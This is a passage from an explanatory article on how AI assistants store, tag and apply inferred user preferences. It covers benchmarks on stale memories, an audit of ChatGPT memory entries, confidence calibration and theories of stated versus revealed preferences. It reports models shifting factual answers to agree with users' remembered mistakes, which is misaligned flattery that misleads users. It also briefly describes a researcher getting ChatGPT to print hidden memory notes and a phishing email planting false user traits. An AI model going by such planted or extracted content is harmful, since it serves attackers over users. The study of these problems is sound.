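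The insights may still be useful. Twelve other people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, actions that an AI agent proposed for their own tasks. Actions based on the insights scored 4.60 for addressing underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

### Preferences that have expired or do not apply

An inference can be right when the assistant makes it and still lead to a bad reply later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for gear because they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user says they broke a leg playing basketball. They never mention cycling again, but an assistant planning their commute should not suggest going by bike.

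The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and tested each one with three kinds of question. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general model they tested. The middle column covers changes to the same fact, such as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. The last column covers indirect changes, such as the broken leg.

| Question | Same fact changed | Indirect change |
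|---|---|---|
| Asks directly, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?" | 92% | 69% |
| Makes an ordinary request, such as a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |
| Assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for a bike ridden daily | 30% | 14% |

A model that could identify an old fact as out of date usually still answered as if it were current when a question assumed it was. In one memory system, built on the older GPT-4o mini, a search found the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but the answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. A prototype from Chao and colleagues checks older entries as soon as new information arrives and marks each as active, stale or unknown. With GPT-4o mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it still handled fewer than half of the ordinary requests correctly.

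Some of the benchmark's correct answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in their boot in dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that they no longer live in Portland. The user might be on holiday, and a sensible assistant would ask. Similarly, the broken leg stops the user from cycling for a few months but doesn't change whether they enjoy it. If the assistant deleted the preference, it would be wrong again once the leg healed.

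A preference can also be current but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with strong rhythms and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that applies this preference will recommend something that keeps the user awake. In the paper's test, RPEval, a model sees one stored preference and one request, and decides whether the preference should determine the reply, merely inform it or play no part. When the right answer was to ignore the preference, people chose it 86% of the time. The four models chose it between 6% and 38% of the time, even though their prompt told them to consider whether the preference applied. Random guessing would have scored 33%.

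Feng and colleagues compared how well four models ignore irrelevant preferences and report that the more capable ones did worse. GPT-5 scored 12%, below GPT-4.1's 28%, but the smallest model scored lowest, and four models are too few to establish a trend. Newer models may also behave differently.

To fix this, the researchers have the model consider how a person with each possible intention would have worded the request. Someone who wanted energetic music, for example, would be unlikely to ask for help sleeping. They report that this method fixed nearly 80% of the bad replies they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

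In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that remembers a user likes concise writing and leaves required details out of a team report. They also describe assistants that treat a remembered belief as evidence. In a pilot study, they placed a user's mistaken memory before a factual question, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. This raised the share of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers that agreed with the mistake from 24.3% to 52.3%. An assistant may need to remember a user's beliefs, but they should not change its answers to factual questions.

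### What ChatGPT has stored about people

Outsiders rarely see what a commercial assistant has inferred, but European data protection law lets people request a copy of their data. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users had requested under this law and donated. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Claude and Gemini also have memory features, but the study covers only ChatGPT.

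ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request to remember something. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "note that". The terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the true share of requested entries may be somewhat higher than 4%.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. One example in the paper is an entry about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But the category is broad, and 73% of its entries recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as wanting to learn Spanish. Legally sensitive data appeared in 7% of all entries, and about a third of the people had health information stored. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store such information unless the user asks.

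Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said. This figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in that user's record, not the share of entries that were accurate. The record also included earlier memory entries, which ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared entries only with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63%. Word overlap is a crude measure because an entry can share words with a message and still contradict it, as "User is not vegetarian" does with "I am vegetarian".

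In a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o read each entry alongside the user's record and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries received unfairly low ratings because GPT-4o could not see a file the user had uploaded. By this count, up to 23% of the entries were inferred observations, meaning claims that the user did not state but the system concluded from evidence.

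Even an entry that repeats the user's words exactly can be false. The first row of the table is from the audit, where GPT-4o rated the entry weakly supported. The other rows are invented.

| What the user wrote | What the assistant stores | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me bands like Nirvana" | User likes Nirvana | The user is choosing a present for a nephew |
| "Translate this: I'm allergic to shellfish" | User is allergic to shellfish | Somebody else wrote the message |
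| "I care more about accuracy than style" | User values accuracy over style | The user is mistaken about how they judge replies |
| "I'm training for a marathon" | User is training for a marathon | The race was last spring |

Dash and colleagues compared the entries with the conversations, not with what the donors would say about themselves. Their figures therefore measure how faithfully the entries reflect the conversations, and can't be used to set an upper or lower limit on how many entries are true. An unsupported guess that happened to be right would still count against ChatGPT in the audit.

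### ChatGPT's memory since 2026

The audited entries come from an older design of ChatGPT's memory. When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT kept a list of separate facts that it wrote during conversations, and these tended to go out of date. A year later the company added a background process, called dreaming, that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a new version that can replace the list entirely and that revises memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

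Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has concluded about them, correct it, and say which topics it should raise. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is incomplete and may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or taken from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Those sources can include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT may also list sources beneath a reply, but the list may not include everything that shaped the reply. A false inference could therefore affect the answers a user receives without appearing anywhere the user can see.

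If a user selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the information less often, but the original source remains. A user who chose this option because the information was false would also need to enter a correction. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that ChatGPT saved from it.

OpenAI compared its 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on three abilities: recalling facts about the user, following preferences, and staying current. It reports that the 2026 system improved on all three, with a "substantial lift" on the last. These are the company's own tests, and they measure whether ChatGPT makes good use of what it remembers. For instance, they check whether a user who has said they are vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when asking for help with meals.

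None of the tests OpenAI describes covers a case in which a user's words and behaviour differ. Its examples of preferences are all things the user said. Even the one it calls implicit is a statement, "I live near San Francisco", from which ChatGPT should conclude that the user wants local options. Suppose a user who has said they are vegetarian now asks for a chicken recipe every week. They may have changed their diet, or they may be cooking for their family. A test that only checks for vegetarian suggestions would give full marks to an assistant that took no account of these requests.

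## How can an inferred observation carry its evidence and confidence?

A memory entry that reads "User is vegetarian" can't also record that the user asks for a chicken recipe every week. The assistant can leave the entry alone, overwrite it, or add a second entry that contradicts it. In each case, a later reader can't tell where either claim came from or how far to trust it. An evidence tag and a confidence tag would help. The evidence tag records whether a claim is based on something the user said, something the user did, or an inference, and points to the source. The confidence tag records, in words or as a number, the system's estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

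### Storing evidence first and interpreting it later

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before today's chat assistants. Judy Kay's *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001) gives the example of Jane, whose electronic newspaper picks stories for her. If Jane wonders why it offers her a story about a Flipper film, she should be able to look up the evidence, such as high ratings she gave similar films or orders she placed with an online service. Kay wants this mainly because people should feel in control of a system that adapts to them.

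Personis, a software framework for user models, puts Kay's approach into practice. When an application collects information about the user, it sends the item to the user model, which adds the date, the application's name and the type of evidence, and appends the item to a list. Personis interprets this evidence only when an application requests information about the user. A filter first removes any evidence that the application isn't allowed to access, and then a rule called a resolver interprets the rest. A resolver can be very simple or run a full Bayesian calculation.

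Suppose the list for "preferred reply length" includes these items about the user who saved "Keep answers brief". The entries are invented.

| Date | Source | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Settings page | Stated | "Keep answers brief" |
| 5 March | Chat about tax | Behavioural | Asked for the reasons |
| 9 March | Chat about a recipe | Behavioural | Took the short answer and moved on |
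| 12 March | Chat about tax | Behavioural | Asked for the exceptions |
| 20 March | Chat about tax | Behavioural | Asked for an example |

One resolver might return the user's most recent statement, which gives "brief" because the user has said nothing about length since 2 March. Another might take a majority of the last three items, which gives "detailed" because two of them are requests for more. The first could guide the next reply, while the second could be used to find settings that may be out of date. Neither deletes anything, so they can disagree without harm. The Personis documentation advises developers to "Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!"

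The system can also run a resolver on the list as it stood on an earlier date. The majority rule would have returned "brief" on 9 March, and the request on 12 March changed the result. A user who asks why the replies grew longer can therefore see which item caused the change.

Many memory systems for language models cannot store an inferred observation with its evidence and confidence. According to a comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), one such system, Mem0, overwrites or deletes old facts and loses track of where they came from. Suppose an assistant changed several users' entries from "prefers brief answers" to "prefers detailed answers", and its developer then discovered that some of the changes were based on short tax answers that had been poor. Without the evidence, the developer could not tell which users' entries to restore.

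A bad resolver will misinterpret the evidence even if the system keeps good records of it. Complete records also contain remarks that people would rather erase, and a user's request to delete something should take priority over keeping the records complete.

### How a General User Model forms a claim

Kay's approach needs applications to supply evidence about topics that a designer has listed in advance. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, remove that restriction by having language models write the claims. Their General User Model, or GUM, takes in screenshots, emails, notifications and other records of what a person does on a computer. It works in seven steps:

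1. Observation. The system records what happened, with the source and time. A filter tries to block anything the user would not want recorded, such as a bank password.
2. Reasoning. A language model explains what the observation suggests about the user. When one of the researchers kept switching between a paper and a video of an ice cream recipe, it wrote that the user appeared distracted.
3. Proposition. From the observation and the reasoning, the model writes a claim, such as "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing."
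4. Confidence. The model scores the supporting evidence from 1 to 10, and the system converts the score to a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Decay. The model gives the claim another score for how quickly it will go out of date.
6. Retrieval. The system searches for older propositions with similar wording, gives preference to recent ones, and has a model judge which of them are related.
7. Revision. The model rewrites related propositions in the light of the new one, along with their reasoning, confidence and decay.

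Each proposition keeps links to its supporting observations. If its confidence falls to zero, the system hides it from ordinary searches but does not delete it.

Revision is probably the riskiest step. In the paper's example, the claim about viewing recipes while writing has a confidence of 6. A new claim, that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also has a confidence of 6. The model combines them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and gives this a 10. A second incident justifies more confidence that the user looks at recipes during work, but two incidents hardly establish that this happens regularly or that it distracts the user.

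The paper also appears to use the decay score in two opposite senses. The text gives "Author is a Ph.D. student" as a claim that decays slowly, with a score of 1.0, and an afternoon's debugging as a passing one, with a score of 0.6. In the search step, however, the system multiplies a claim's relevance by:

*exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)*

After one day, the debugging claim keeps 30% of its relevance and the Ph.D. claim only 14%, because a higher score makes a claim fade faster under the formula as printed. Either the formula or the scoring scale is presumably a mistake, but a developer who copied both would build a system that loses lasting facts first.

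GUM also treats explicit feedback like any other observation. Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant on it called Gumbo, whose suggestions users can rate or comment on. Gumbo turns a thumbs-down into the sentence "User disliked the following suggestion" and feeds it back to the model as another observation. That is reasonable for a single click, which can mean many things. It is less suitable when a user writes "I don't have a dog", because the model may treat this as one observation among dozens that suggest otherwise. Users can edit or delete propositions, but only if they find the right one. In Personis, a resolver could use the evidence type to give the user's statement priority.

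### Scoring the confidence tags

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that claims given 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score:

*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Here *p* is the confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The table has four invented claims as worked examples.

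| Claim | Confidence | True? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user lives in Leeds | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| The user enjoys cooking | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| The user has a dog | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| The user plans to change jobs | 0.4 | Yes | 0.36 |

The errors add up to 0.90, so the Brier score is 0.90 / 4 = 0.225. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Honest tags score better on average. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, a tag of 0.7 produces an average error of 0.21, while a tag of 1 produces 0.30.

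Tagging every claim 0.5 would score 0.25 regardless of which claims were true. Tagging all four claims 0.75, the share that are true, would score 0.1875. This is better than 0.225, even though identical tags don't help an assistant tell true claims from false ones. A Brier score therefore means little until we compare it with the score from a constant tag.

In the email study, 18 people each ran a GUM on their last 200 emails. They then judged ten of its propositions, chosen to cover a range of confidence levels, and ten from each of two simpler versions. Participants judged 76% of the full system's propositions correct, and its Brier score was 0.17 (lower is better). Without the retrieval step, 73% were judged correct, but the Brier score was 0.36. Retrieval barely changed accuracy but made the confidence scores much better, perhaps because the model could check each claim against related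 emails from weeks earlier.

Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, meaning claims were true more often than their scores implied. Shaikh and colleagues regard this as the safer mistake, because an overconfident system may act on a preference the user does not have. Their prompt probably contributed to the underconfidence. In it, they ask the model how much evidence supports the claim and tell it to be conservative, but a claim can be very likely true even with little evidence for it.

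The GUM's Brier score of 0.17 is less impressive when compared with the 0.18 that a system would get by giving every claim a confidence of 76%, a difference within the margin of error. No system would know its own accuracy in advance, but the comparison suggests the scores did little to separate true claims from false ones, except at the very top, where all the claims were true. In a second study, five people let a GUM watch their screens for five days. They judged 79% of its propositions correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than giving every proposition a confidence of 50%. Shaikh and colleagues describe these propositions as calibrated, but a system that gives low scores to mostly true claims is not well calibrated, even if it is cautious.

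Claims with high confidence scores could also be wrong. One participant found fairly high scores on claims about their interests that came from a phishing email. The system had kept a link to the email but apparently did not factor in that a stranger had written it.

### What did "Confidence=high" mean in ChatGPT?

Soon after ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations in April 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got the model to print the notes it was receiving about him, and published them in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*. One set, introduced as "assumed user preferences based on past conversations", contained 15 notes, each ending with the label "Confidence=high". Rehberger never saw any other value. Models can invent details when asked to print such material, so he checked the findings on a second account. Users could not see or edit the notes in ChatGPT's settings.

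A label that never varies cannot help an assistant choose between two conflicting notes. It also doesn't show what the system was confident about. Rehberger's first note makes two claims: that he had often requested output in formats such as XML and JSON, which programmers use for structured data, and that he prefers such output. Anyone with the chat history could confirm the first. The second is much less certain, because another note describes him testing AI systems with structured tasks, and he may have wanted those formats only for the tests. When one label covers both claims, the second can easily seem as certain as the first.

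Other notes described their evidence more fully. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) includes notes from the programmer Simon Willison's own account, many with dates. One called him an avid birdwatcher with a fondness for pelicans, and cited conversations about pelican migration, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios between June and October 2024. These details let a reader see that some of the evidence is weak, since people joke about pelicans without watching birds. But the note didn't link to the conversations, so a reader couldn't check how many were jokes.

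None of this showed when a note should apply. Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. The location was correct, but he hadn't asked for it. OpenAI later let users confine memory to a single project, and has since redesigned the whole feature.

### Can a model judge its own confidence?

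In GUM, the number in the confidence tag is the one a language model writes when asked how confident it is. Researchers have mostly tested such numbers on questions with known answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Models differ widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who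 had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A developer who switches to a smaller model to save money may therefore make the confidence tags meaningless without noticing.

The confidence that very small models report can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. This resembles the notes that Rehberger found.

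Claims about people may be harder to judge than arithmetic, and there is less evidence on them. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer. The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
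|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer was unrelated to whether that answer was correct. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and only slightly (correlation 0.12). Three of the six models were more confident when they were wrong. An assistant that acted only on its high-confidence inferences would gain little from such scores, and with those three models it would do worse than if it ignored the scores.

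Lee used only three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype that formal writing comes from older people, so the percentages do not indicate how models perform on ordinary writing. A larger natural dataset gave a similar result. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) used models to predict what particular people on a Luxembourgish platform would "like" next, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to their own output. Off-the-shelf models assigned high confidence to their errors. Training them for the task improved both the predictions and the confidence estimates.

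Part of the difficulty may be how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence is almost unrelated to that information. Developers with access to the internal activity could use it to estimate confidence. Others can follow *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) and treat the stated confidence as one noisy observation to combine with other evidence.

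Developers can also check how often the tagged claims are correct. Suppose users review 100 claims that the system tagged "high" and confirm 77 of them. "High" then means about 77%, give or take eight points. Developers need to check each kind of claim separately, because "high" may mean 95% for the city someone lives in and 50% for the reason they asked a question. Users' verdicts on claims about their motives are also uncertain.

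### A sample record

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing design to a full record. It trains a model to write each memory in four fields: the claim, the evidence, the scope and the status, which can be active, superseded by a newer preference or retracted at the user's request. The records have no confidence field and no list of alternative explanations. On PersonaMem-v2, the test built from simulated users, they made two assistant models only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points more accurate than plain-text memories from a similarly trained model did.

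The record below combines features of these systems with the distinction between words, actions and inferences. Nobody has tested this combination, and the record's contents are invented. It describes the user who asked for brief answers, after five short replies about recipes and five about tax.

| Field | Said | Done | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The user asked for brief answers | The user asked for more after four of ten short replies | The user wants brief answers on recipes and fuller ones on tax |
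| Source | Settings page: "Keep answers brief" | Messages 12, 19, 31 and 40, and the log of all ten replies | The "said" and "done" entries |
| Date | 2 March | 5 to 23 March | 24 March |
| Scope | None given | Recipes: no requests after five replies. Tax: four requests after five replies | Recipes and tax only |
| Confidence | 99% that the user saved this setting | 99% that the user sent these messages | 60% that this explains them |
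| Rival explanations | Not needed | Not needed | The user wants brevity everywhere, but the short tax answers left out the main point (40%). The user has changed their mind. The user reads more than they would like to |
| User's verdict | Not needed | Not needed | Not yet asked |

The source field keeps an inference from being treated as a fact that nobody can trace. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, adapted GUM to ChatGPT histories so that each inference linked back to the messages behind it, and showed the results to 18 regular users. Participants rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate, though the sample was not random, because they picked about half and the system chose the rest for their sensitivity. In one error, the system took a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the participant. In another, it treated a single request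 as a habit, and the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time". Errors like these are much easier to spot when the user can see the original message.

Links also let a system find what else to reconsider when evidence changes. *PACMI* (2026) describes an agent that learns a hotel has sold out. The system marks its old record of the hotel's availability as superseded, then flags a claim that relied on that record as needing verification. Similarly, if the user deletes the setting "Keep answers brief", the system can find the inference that relied on it and check whether it still holds. Ordinary software should copy the message numbers, because a language model can make them up. HabitusMem's model writes its own citations, and Lu and colleagues checked the format of its training examples but not whether their contents were true.

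A date lets the system treat a marathon last spring differently from one next month. An inference needs the dates of its evidence as well as its own date. Otherwise, a claim the system rewrote yesterday looks current even if all the supporting messages are a year old.

Scope keeps a preference about one thing from being applied to everything else, as happened with the Half Moon Bay sign. The scope under "said" is left blank because the user never specified one, and the system should not fill it in. Lu and colleagues tested scope with constructed cases in which a preference applied only when the user was with a partner. When the user was alone, one assistant model chose correctly in ten out of ten cases with the full records and in seven with plain text. The other chose correctly in only two out of ten, even with the full records.

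Without the list of rival explanations, an assistant would keep only the first plausible one and have no alternatives to consider when it saw new evidence. But listing alternatives does not make a model better at choosing between them. When Lee asked models to divide 100% among the three possible writers of each text, DeepSeek V4's first choice was still correct only 18% of the time.

Recording the user's verdict on an inference keeps the system from asking the same question twice or restoring a claim the user has rejected. The verdict needs more options than "true" and "false", because participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues wanted some inferences corrected but were content for the system to keep others as long as it restricted their use. Participants did not consider it useful for the system to know 14% of the inferences they rated accurate. The system should record even a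 confirmation as another dated statement from the user, since people can be wrong about themselves.

Recording a verdict does not ensure that the assistant will follow it. In ten further cases from Lu and colleagues, a user had withdrawn a preference, and the records marked this correctly every time. But one assistant model gave the right answer in only one case, and the other in only two. A safer system would filter out withdrawn claims before they reach the model, as Personis can do for evidence that an application may not use. The filter would also have to cover old messages, because the assistant might infer the same preference from them again.

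The record has separate confidence tags for what happened and why, because evidence that something happened doesn't show why it happened. A system with only one tag might store "User wants detailed tax answers, 99%", even though the 99% applies only to the messages. The 60% comes from the Bayesian calculation used earlier for this user. Here it also assumes a one-in-four chance that the short tax answers left out the main point, in which case anyone would ask for more 70% of the time. If the chance of that omission were one in two, the 60% would fall to 43%. The calculation also ignores the last two explanations in the record, so 60% is probably a little high.

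Suppose the user now asks for more after another 40 short tax answers of the same unknown quality. The system can be certain that this user often asks for more about tax, but its confidence in the inference stays at 60%, because poor answers would also lead to these requests.

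## When words and behaviour conflict, which should an assistant follow?

Suppose every factual question about the user who saved "Keep answers brief" has been settled. The assistant's short tax answers were good, the user saved the setting to spend less time reading, and the user gives in to curiosity each evening. The assistant still has to decide how long the next reply should be. More data will not help, because the remaining disagreement is about what an assistant owes someone whose words and behaviour conflict. The assistant could follow the statement, the behaviour, or what the person would endorse on reflection. It could also stop treating preferences as the final standard and do whatever suits its role.

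### Following the statement

The case for following the statement is that people have authority over their own affairs. How long someone reads in the evening is up to them, and they chose to save the setting and can remove it. Users can also easily check whether an assistant followed their instruction. Someone who asked for three sentences can count them, but has no similar way to check the assistant's conclusion that they would prefer ten. This matters most when the developer profits from longer replies. If its assistant may set aside an instruction whenever it infers a different wish, the developer has a motive to favour the profitable inference.

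The main objection to following users' words is that people word things carelessly, like the traveller who asked for the cheapest flight and forgot to rule out extremely long layovers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, gives the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" but may well want several to choose from. But someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the assistant to change its content.

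A defender of stated preferences can accept both examples, because interpreting a statement is different from overriding it. One test is whether the user, if shown the assistant's interpretation, would say "yes, that's what I meant". Reading "brief" as "without padding" might well pass. Reading it as "long, since you always ask for more" would fail, even if the user admitted that the assistant had a point.

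A request is also a statement, which makes some conflicts harder to resolve. When a user who asked for brief answers writes "explain that in full", the assistant has two conflicting instructions, and a rule of following stated preferences doesn't settle which one applies. The assistant should usually follow the later, more specific instruction, because people often make exceptions to their own rules. But a user may also write, "Don't let me order takeaway this month, even if I ask." That user expects to give a conflicting instruction later and has already said that the earlier one should count.

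### Following the behaviour

Behaviour shows what people will give up. A user can say that accuracy, brevity and warmth all matter without having to choose between them. If the same user keeps cutting friendly openings so that an email fits on a phone screen, the assistant learns how much warmth they will give up for brevity. Behaviour can also correct a flattering self-image. Someone may announce a diet because their doctor expects it, and an assistant that plans every meal around the announcement follows the doctor's idea of the person rather than what the person wants.

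But behaviour also reflects impulse, as the research on flattery and long sessions suggests, and an assistant that follows behaviour may encourage those impulses. The economists Beshears and colleagues make this objection more precise by listing five circumstances in which choices are especially likely to depart from a person's actual interests. The examples in the table apply their list to assistants.

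| Circumstance | Example |
|---|---|
| Passive choice | The user has never changed the default reply length |
| Complexity | The user accepts the first of 30 insurance plans |
| Little experience | The user picks a tone for their first letter of condolence |
| Marketing by others | A sponsored product appears at the top of a shortlist |
| Costs and benefits at different times | The user reads on tonight and is tired tomorrow |

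A user's repeated edits to the same weekly report are good evidence of what the user wants, even if there are only a few of them. A thousand late-night follow-up questions may be much weaker evidence, but a system that weights behaviour only by how often it occurs will give them more weight than the edits.

### Which choices should count?

Sometimes a person's choices contradict each other, and an observer cannot simply follow them all. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to handle this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), without assuming that one set of choices expresses the real person. They describe each choice by the set of available options, *X*, and by a surrounding condition, *d*. The condition might be the time of day or the default option. It can change what the person picks, but it gives an adviser no reason to value the options differently. If *C(X, d)* is what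 the person would pick, then:

*x beats y if y is never in C(X, d) when X contains both x and y, whatever d is*

A student might have a choice of a worked explanation, the bare answer or a lecture on the value of effort. The student picks the explanation on Sunday afternoons and the answer late at night, but never picks the lecture when either of the others is available. An assistant using this rule would therefore never give the lecture, but would have no basis in the student's choices for preferring either the explanation or the answer.

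Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to reduce the conflict by excluding choices that the person made while misunderstanding the options. If the student thought that copying an answer was as good for the exam as working it out, the analyst can exclude the late-night choices and favour the explanation. If the student understood the difference and was merely tired, the analyst has no grounds to exclude those choices, and the conflict remains. The rule is cautious, which seems right for a system that knows little about the person. But it often leaves cases of failed self-control unresolved, and those are the cases where designers most want an answer.

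### Following what the person would endorse

An endorsed preference would fill that gap by letting an assistant criticise both a careless instruction and a late-night impulse by the person's own standards. It also fits what people value in a good lawyer or an old friend, who will sometimes say, "Are you sure? You told me you were trying to stop."

Someone has to estimate what a user would want after careful thought. This is surely harder than predicting the user's survey answers, which current models get right only about half the time when given about a month of that person's activity logs. When the evidence runs out, the system may fall back on what a sensible person would want, which in practice means whatever counts as sensible to its developers or in its training data. The result is paternalism, even if everyone involved believes they are serving the user's own aims.

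Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden make a deeper objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). In their view, much of behavioural welfare economics is based on a picture of a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to correct for the shell and recover the inner agent's preferences. They argue that nobody has shown that this inner agent exists.

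In a well-known example, customers at a cafeteria tend to take whichever food comes first, so a customer may choose cake on one day and fruit on another. Economists commonly treat this as an error and ask what the customer would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning power and complete self-control. But a customer with all three might still feel more like cake when the cake comes first, without having missed a fact or made a mistake in logic. If so, there may be no true preference between cake and fruit to recover.

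This objection applies most directly to economists who, like Beshears and colleagues, look for a person's actual interests behind their choices. Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule avoids it, because the rule allows for pairs of options in which neither beats the other. The objection is also stronger for cake than for matters such as allergies. Almost anyone with a peanut allergy would endorse avoiding peanuts, however the food was arranged. Some endorsed preferences are probably stable, and others probably don't exist until somebody asks. Checking whether the person's answers stay consistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, can help an assistant tell which kind it is dealing with. If the answers vary, an assistant that guides the person's reflection may also determine what the person concludes.

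### Doing what suits the assistant's role

The previous three positions assume that the assistant should satisfy the person's preferences once it has found the right ones. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. They also say it is unclear what it would mean to align a system with someone whose preferences change or conflict across contexts. People whose words and behaviour diverge often have such preferences.

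Part of their argument concerns values that a person has no fixed way to compare. Suppose an explanation scores 8 for learning and 2 for ease, and a bare answer scores 3 for learning and 9 for ease. A standard model gives learning a weight *w* and ease a weight of 1 − *w*, so the explanation is better if:

*8w + 2(1 − w) > 3w + 9(1 − w)*

This simplifies to *w* > 7/12, or about 0.58. The student's September instruction suggests a weight above that, while the late-night requests suggest one below it. A system that must use a single weight will treat at least one of them as noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several alternatives, including models that allow a range of weights. If the student's weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, such a model ranks neither option above the other. It can still reject a confusing explanation that scores 7 for learning and 1 for ease, because the good explanation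 scores higher on both.

When preferences don't settle whether to follow a user's words or behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant look to the standards of its role. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant should meet an ideal of a good assistant. Human roles show how this could work. A tutor who does a pupil's homework is a bad tutor, even if the pupil is delighted. A waiter who refuses to bring steak to a customer who once mentioned being vegetarian is a bad waiter. Both face someone whose words and behaviour differ, but the tutor should give more weight to what the pupil says, and the waiter to what the customer orders.

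Role standards also protect other people. A student may want to cheat in an exam even after reflection, and it would still be wrong for an assistant to help, however accurately it had inferred that preference.

However, a general-purpose assistant may switch from tutor to waiter within a few hours, and it has no long professional tradition to draw on. Specific standards also require knowledge of the user's preferences, because a good tutor needs to know whether the pupil wants to understand calculus or merely to pass. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on the standards, but for the largest chat assistants, the developers currently write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and do not claim that its arguments are decisive. Its strongest contribution to this question is probably that the same conflict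 between words and behaviour can call for different responses in different roles.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the document the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says its models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The table compares the two documents on the most relevant points.

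| Topic | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instructions | Read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" | Purely literal obedience fails in cases the user did not foresee |
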